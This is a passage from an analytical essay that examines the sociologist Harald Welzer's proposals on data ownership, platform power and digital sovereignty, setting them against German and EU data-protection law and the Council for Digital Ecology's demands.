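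By 2021 Welzer had an answer to the general charge, whether or not he had Ecker in mind. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that digital technology is "just a tool" and that it would be stupid to be against a tool. An algorithm that detects tumours has the same basic construction as one that recognises faces. He thought a free society should want the first because it helps patients, and reject the second because it does nothing for democracy or even for security. He made the same distinction in transport, saying that self-driving cars solve none of the ecological problems of traffic but that software can help a town run on-demand buses.

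His examples of responsible citizens used digital media. He named Rezo, a YouTuber whose video attacking the governing Christian Democrats reached millions of people before the 2019 European election. Welzer said Rezo does what any citizen in a democracy should do, only with his own means. He also praised Fridays for Future, the school strike movement for climate protection, which had no funding but organised extremely well because it used social media to share material and arrange meeting places.

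This is a much better position than the one Ecker attacks, and it fits the American experiment, in which people who left the platforms took less part in politics. But "just a tool" is too simple, as Welzer himself had said earlier the same evening, when he argued that digital technology changes how people see themselves and agreed with the economist Shoshana Zuboff that it is invasive and enters every area of life. Unlike a hammer, a digital device can also send its manufacturer data on who used it and for how long.

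The difference matters even for the uses Welzer admires. Everyone who watches Rezo does so on a platform that belongs to Google. Hesse gives an example from political campaigning. The petition site change.org received a Big Brother Award, a negative prize for data collectors, in 2016. Hesse considers well founded the suspicion that companies behind such sites classify the people who sign and trade in their addresses. Those people were using the tool as Welzer recommends, but they had no say in what happened to their data afterwards.

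## What does Welzer ask of law and democratic institutions?

Welzer wants legislators to do what he no longer expects from individual users. In September 2021 he told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that it was an illusion to think people would stop downloading an app if they knew more about it, because they already download apps they know aren't good for them. He doesn't blame them, because most are busy with jobs, families and everyday problems.

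Clarissa Henning asked whether the state then had a duty to protect people from themselves. Welzer was wary of the idea because totalitarian governments can use it to justify themselves. He turned instead to rules for the companies that take the data.

If voters don't care about their data, as Welzer's diagnosis suggests, a politician gains little by upsetting the companies. Welzer saw signs of this in that autumn's federal election campaign, where digitalisation came up mainly as a matter of faster broadband. But in 1983 Germans cared a great deal about their data, and they gained a new constitutional right as a result.

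### The census ruling of 1983

That year the West German government wanted to send census takers to every household. The census law also let local authorities check the answers against their registers of residents. Citizens' groups across the country called for a boycott, and several people, among them the Hamburg lawyers Gisela Wild and Maja Stadler-Euler, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 December 1983 the court struck down the rules for sharing the answers, and the census did not take place until 1987.

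The judges derived a right to informational self-determination (*informationelle Selbstbestimmung*) from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. In principle, this right lets people decide who may learn what about their lives. The judges argued that people who can't tell what others know about them become cautious. Someone who thinks the authorities are recording who goes to a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as that person. They added that because of computers, no data was trivial any longer, since a machine can combine an address with other harmless facts to reveal something new.

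Brink reminded Welzer of this ruling when Welzer complained that he had no idea what others knew about him. Welzer's demand for digital sovereignty, meaning citizens' control over what others know about them and do with that knowledge, is very close to the right the court recognized. The main difference is that the court was dealing with the state, whereas Brink thought large companies now do much more to restrict privacy.

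The boycott also casts some doubt on Welzer's view that people don't care. It fits his remark to Brink that people defend themselves once they can see who has power over them, so their indifference could change.

### Should people own their data?

Welzer's most far-reaching proposal is that personal data should belong to the person it comes from and that companies should not be allowed to appropriate it. He argued that new products appear so quickly that legislators are always regulating the previous one, while a general rule would also cover products that nobody has invented yet. He expected this rule to make a great many business models impossible. Where the public has an interest in using data, as in health care, he suggested that a trustee manage it on people's behalf.

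Welzer was less strict when Brink raised a real case. Brink insisted that employees need not tell their employer whether they have had a Covid vaccination. Welzer called the matter difficult and said he favoured an exception during the pandemic. His answer is reasonable, but he reached it by weighing one person's privacy against other people's health, without appealing to ownership.

Henning raised a different objection. If people can exchange either money or data for a service, only those with enough money will keep their privacy. Welzer, irritated, said that the social question always comes up when somebody wants to change something, often from people who would never otherwise do anything for the poor but suddenly worry about their pork steaks. Brink pressed the point by citing Apple, which he said leaves its customers' data alone but charges a lot for the device. Welzer replied that every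 question is a social question in an unequal society.

Welzer says here what he thinks of the people who object, but he does not answer them. From November 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave Europeans the choice Henning had described. They could agree to personalised advertising or pay at least 9.99 euros a month (about 120 euros a year). In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for not offering an equivalent service that used less personal data.

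Welzer's better answer, given almost as an afterthought, was that data should probably not be tradable at all, since they are something like air, which nobody should appropriate privately. This would keep people who are short of money from having to sell their data. But people would then not own their data in the ordinary sense, as they own a bicycle, because they could not sell them. Their right to their data would look more like the right to vote, which every citizen has but cannot sell.

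European law already treats personal data in roughly this way. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects them as a personal right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people withdraw their consent at any time and often demand that a company erase what it holds. If data were property, a company could buy them and keep them, and people would have less protection than they do now.

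Ownership also fails because most of the interesting data concern more than one person. If Anna writes to Ben about their quarrel, the message is about both of them. A genetic test also reveals something about the customer's brother. Giving everyone concerned a veto would make many ordinary uses impossible, and giving one person ownership would leave the others unprotected. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court held that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person is also a picture of social reality. In 2019 the German government's Data Ethics Commission advised against creating new exclusive rights in data.

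The EU took the same view in the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers data from connected products such as cars and washing machines. The Act gives users a right to access the data but not ownership of it. A driver can, for example, have the manufacturer send the car's data to an independent garage.

The GDPR provides the reversal Welzer wants, at least on paper, because a company needs a legal ground before it may use anyone's data, but these grounds are easy to claim. Helbing and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that academics need every participant's informed consent for a harmless experiment, while platforms need only one click under a hundred pages of terms. They also thought that the usual collection of personal data broke European data protection law at the time. If they were right, Europe needed enforcement more than a new kind of property.

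Brink knew of an institution that doesn't depend on people owning their data. German employees elect works councils to represent them all, and the law gives these councils a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor its staff. The councils have begun to negotiate agreements that forbid employers to analyse staff communications. Platform users have no comparable body. One would suit the indifferent majority Welzer describes better than a property right that each of them would have to defend alone.

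### Deciding by use

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their use, much as Welzer does when he accepts tumour detection and rejects facial recognition. Diagnostic software usually counts as "high-risk", so manufacturers may sell it if they meet strict requirements. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places.

But the prohibition has exceptions. The police may search for a kidnapped person, for someone suspected of certain serious crimes, or to avert a terrorist attack, provided that national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Legislators allowed some uses of facial recognition and banned others, whereas Welzer would do without it altogether.

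To support his claim that it adds nothing to security, Welzer referred Brink to *Klick*, a book by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who also signed the appeal by Helbing and colleagues. False alarms are a serious problem. After a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the authorities reported a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would wrongly flag 100 people every day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. But Welzer's claim is too strong, since the technology might help the police find a kidnapped child.

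Welzer's research on rescue gives him a better argument. The police can't use cameras and software to search for a kidnapped child unless somebody has already installed them. A later government that wanted to look for its opponents could use the same equipment and would only have to change the law. Defenders of the exceptions should take this risk into account, though it doesn't prove that the exceptions are wrong.

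### What the Council for Digital Ecology proposed

Welzer helped work out the details through the Council for Digital Ecology (Rat für Digitale Ökologie), which his foundation FUTURZWEI set up in 2020 with him as its spokesman. He told Brink that the council was named for ecology because digital technology enters every area of life, so nobody can regulate one part without affecting the rest. The fifteen members listed in 2021 included Constanze Kurz of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, the Green member of parliament Dieter Janecek, and a representative of the large mail-order company Otto Group.

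The Rat für Digitale Ökologie (the Council) published its main demands in May 2021, before the federal election, in *Deutschland braucht eine nachhaltige Digitalpolitik* ("Germany needs a sustainable digital policy"). The Council wants citizens to decide which data they give to whom and for what purpose, but its main demands do not include data ownership. It also asks for clear rules and strong institutions to protect citizens from spying and fraud.

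It also uses "digital sovereignty" more broadly than Welzer does. Citizens, towns, the federal states and Germany as a whole should all have it, and Germany is supposed to become less dependent on foreign technology. These aims can conflict, because a German data centre may free the country from an American supplier and still let German agencies read everything in it. The Council itself noticed how easily citizens are overlooked. Gaia-X, a project for European cloud services, had more than 200 members, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba, but no consumer association.

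One of the boldest demands is public ownership of digital infrastructure. The Council counts mobile and fibre networks among the basic services that a state owes its people, like water or roads. Private companies could still operate them, and the state would have the first right to buy any network put up for sale. Public ownership would help a village that no company finds profitable to connect. It is less clear how it would protect privacy, given what Welzer told Brink about the security agencies and Pegasus.

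The Council worked out trusteeship in more detail than Welzer had. Patients could donate their data to independent institutions, which would keep the data anonymous and make it available mainly to universities and other research institutes. Identifying a donor from the data would be a crime. The Council wanted a separate law to give public bodies access to some company data, so that a town could, for example, use mobile phone network data to plan its bus routes.

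The EU has since moved in this direction, though with less emphasis on consent. Its regulation on a European Health Data Space, in force since 2025, will open medical records to research from 2029 unless patients object, whereas the Council wanted patients to opt in. The regulation also bars insurers from using the records against patients, as the Council had asked.

Trusteeship fits badly with Welzer's reason for writing *Die smarte Diktatur*. If data outlast governments, so do the trustee's records, and a persecuting regime would not be deterred by a penalty for identifying people. Only data that nobody has collected are safe from it. The Rat für Digitale Ökologie calls for stricter rules to minimize data collection, but it also speaks of "data treasures" that towns and researchers should use. Medical research saves lives now, and such a regime may never come to power, so the sensible compromise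 is to keep only the data researchers need and delete them on a fixed date.

The Council called for a separate digital ministry because each department was pursuing its own approach, and Germany's new government created one in May 2025, almost exactly as the Council had asked. Its first minister, Karsten Wildberger, previously headed an electronics retailer. He may not be the kind of minister the Council had in mind, since it wanted to free digital policy from a purely economic view.

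Later events have also supported the Council's complaint about enforcement. Many large foreign technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Council thought the Irish data protection authority was too lenient, so it wanted the joint board of European authorities to decide such cases. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after the board overruled the Irish authority, which had not planned a fine.

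### Breaking up, slowing down or replacing the platforms

By 2023 Welzer was talking less about property and more about the platforms' power. In Allianz Foundation's *Council for Digital Ecology* (2023), an interview of 27 July, he said that governments could break up the companies or forbid certain practices but lacked the political will, "either out of ignorance or out of interest". Hesse had made a similar demand in 2020, that the state examine whether large monopolies were compatible with democracy and break them up if they were not.

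Splitting a company reduces its power, but the parts may go on collecting data. If Instagram became independent of Facebook, both would still depend on advertising and would compete even harder for their users' time. The Rat für Digitale Ökologie's idea of making services work together is more promising. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, WhatsApp must let other messaging services connect to it if they ask. Someone who leaves WhatsApp could then still write to friends who stay, which removes much of what keeps people from leaving on their own.

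Welzer also proposed short compulsory pauses when people scroll or open an app, so that they notice they are stuck. He believed this could drastically reduce use. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling and other addictive features violated the Digital Services Act, and suggested effective breaks as one remedy. A pause suits Welzer's idea of autonomy well because it leaves the decision to the user, but it would not stop the company from recording what the user does afterwards.

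The same Act comes closer to his original concern by forbidding platforms to target advertisements at children based on their profiles, or at anyone based on sensitive data such as illness, religion or sexual orientation. The Council had warned in 2021 that platforms could infer illnesses from people's browsing and sell this information to advertisers. But platforms may still target adults based on their taste in coffee or shoes, so most of the advertising that Welzer blames for hyperconsumption remains legal.

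His largest proposal in the interview was a non-commercial public network for the whole EU that could keep up with the established ones. It would have no commercial motive to keep people online as long as possible. But it would start without users, so it would probably need the same connection to existing services that the Digital Markets Act requires of WhatsApp. It would probably also need an operator that no government could order to hand over users' messages.

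Helbing and colleagues would be more suspicious of any large central system, whoever owned it. Their ten principles begin with decentralisation. They argued that society is too complicated to steer from the centre, because planners lose local knowledge and often learn only afterwards which goal they should have pursued. Like the census judges and Welzer, they demanded informational self-determination, but they expected more help from technology, including filters that users control. The Digital Services Act gives users a modest version of this control by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling them.

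Welzer and the nine experts agree on the goal. The last of the ten principles is a "digital enlightenment", and the appeal opens with the same passage from Kant that Welzer based *Selbst denken* on. They disagree about the means, because Helbing and his colleagues mostly wanted better systems, while Welzer wants parliaments to decide first whether society needs a system at all.

### Is democracy too slow for this?

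A viewer of the 2021 conversation asked whether digitalisation was moving too fast for democracy, since totalitarian states could react more quickly. Welzer answered that nothing is too fast for democracy and that no historical evidence shows dictatorships doing better. He regards slowness as a strength because, he said, democratic institutions slow down a sudden impulse or a populist idea until somebody has examined it, whereas dictatorships work with moods.

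Earlier that evening he had complained that the authorities could not keep up with new products, and that it was high time to act. The two statements are compatible if legislators make general rules instead of regulating each new app, as he had in mind with data ownership. But slow legislation gives platforms time to grow. The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. In those six years Facebook grew from about one billion users to more than two billion, and by then people had much more to lose by leaving.

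Slow procedures also protect rules that already exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws for business. It would make it easier to train AI on personal data and would narrow the definition of such data, so that some records would no longer count as personal for a company that can't identify the people in them. The Commission also wanted to postpone many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those for facial recognition on recorded footage, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states must approve such changes, which gives opponents time to organise. The European data protection authorities used that time to advise against the new definition.

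Not everything in the package goes against Welzer. It would let people save their privacy preferences once, for instance in a browser, so that websites would no longer have to ask each time. The Rat für Digitale Ökologie had recommended something very similar because constant questions about cookies make protecting privacy laborious.

### Artificial intelligence

Welzer's later comments on AI are harsher than his talk of tools in 2021. In *Gestalten WIR unsere Zukunft*, an undated article for the Catholic diocese of Linz in Austria, he called AI the next ominous promise of salvation. He argued that AI can't be intelligent because human intelligence depends on a body and on a brain whose first task is to keep that body alive, and AI has neither a body nor a will to survive.

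This is really a definition of intelligence, and we can infer little from it about what AI can do. Systems without a body already do work that people need years of training for. The argument also fits poorly with his praise for tumour detection software, which is itself AI.

Welzer recognised that his worry about society doesn't depend on the definition. He wrote that capitalism first exploited soil, water and fossil fuels and now exploits people's inner lives. He thinks algorithms only simulate human communication, so the people who talk to them grow apart from each other and become lonelier. As a remedy, he recommends analog places where people can talk, argue, sing or just hang around. A parish hall or a youth club needs a building and usually some public money, so this proposal too depends on what a town council decides. However, he gives no evidence that AI makes people lonelier, and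 some people may use a chatbot as a poor substitute for company they didn't have anyway.

Hesse had already extended Welzer's argument to AI in 2020. He combined the account of democracy's gradual dissolution in *Die smarte Diktatur* with books by two sociologists, Colin Crouch on companies' control of knowledge and Thomas Wagner on Silicon Valley's faith in superior machines. Many futurists expect a "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Hesse suggested that powerful people could announce the singularity even if it never happened, then govern in the machines' name while elections continued, as they do in Iran, without deciding anything important.

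That is speculation, but it takes Welzer's idea of self-incapacitation further than Welzer does, because people could hand over their decisions to a machine whether or not it was intelligent. Hesse's remedies are mixed. He wants schools to teach critical thinking and make every pupil read Orwell's *1984*. He also wants the state to check private universities and think tanks for their loyalty to democratic principles and close them if necessary, but a government of the kind Welzer fears would welcome inheriting that power.

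DIGITAL X 2026, a business event on digitalisation, listed Welzer as a speaker. Its page *Harald Welzer* gives his central question as whether democracy is losing citizens who can make informed judgements. It also raises the question of whether digital media are altering young people's brains in an uncontrolled experiment, but it presents no findings. If democracy were losing such citizens, Welzer could not simply pass the task from users to legislators, because the same citizens elect the legislators.
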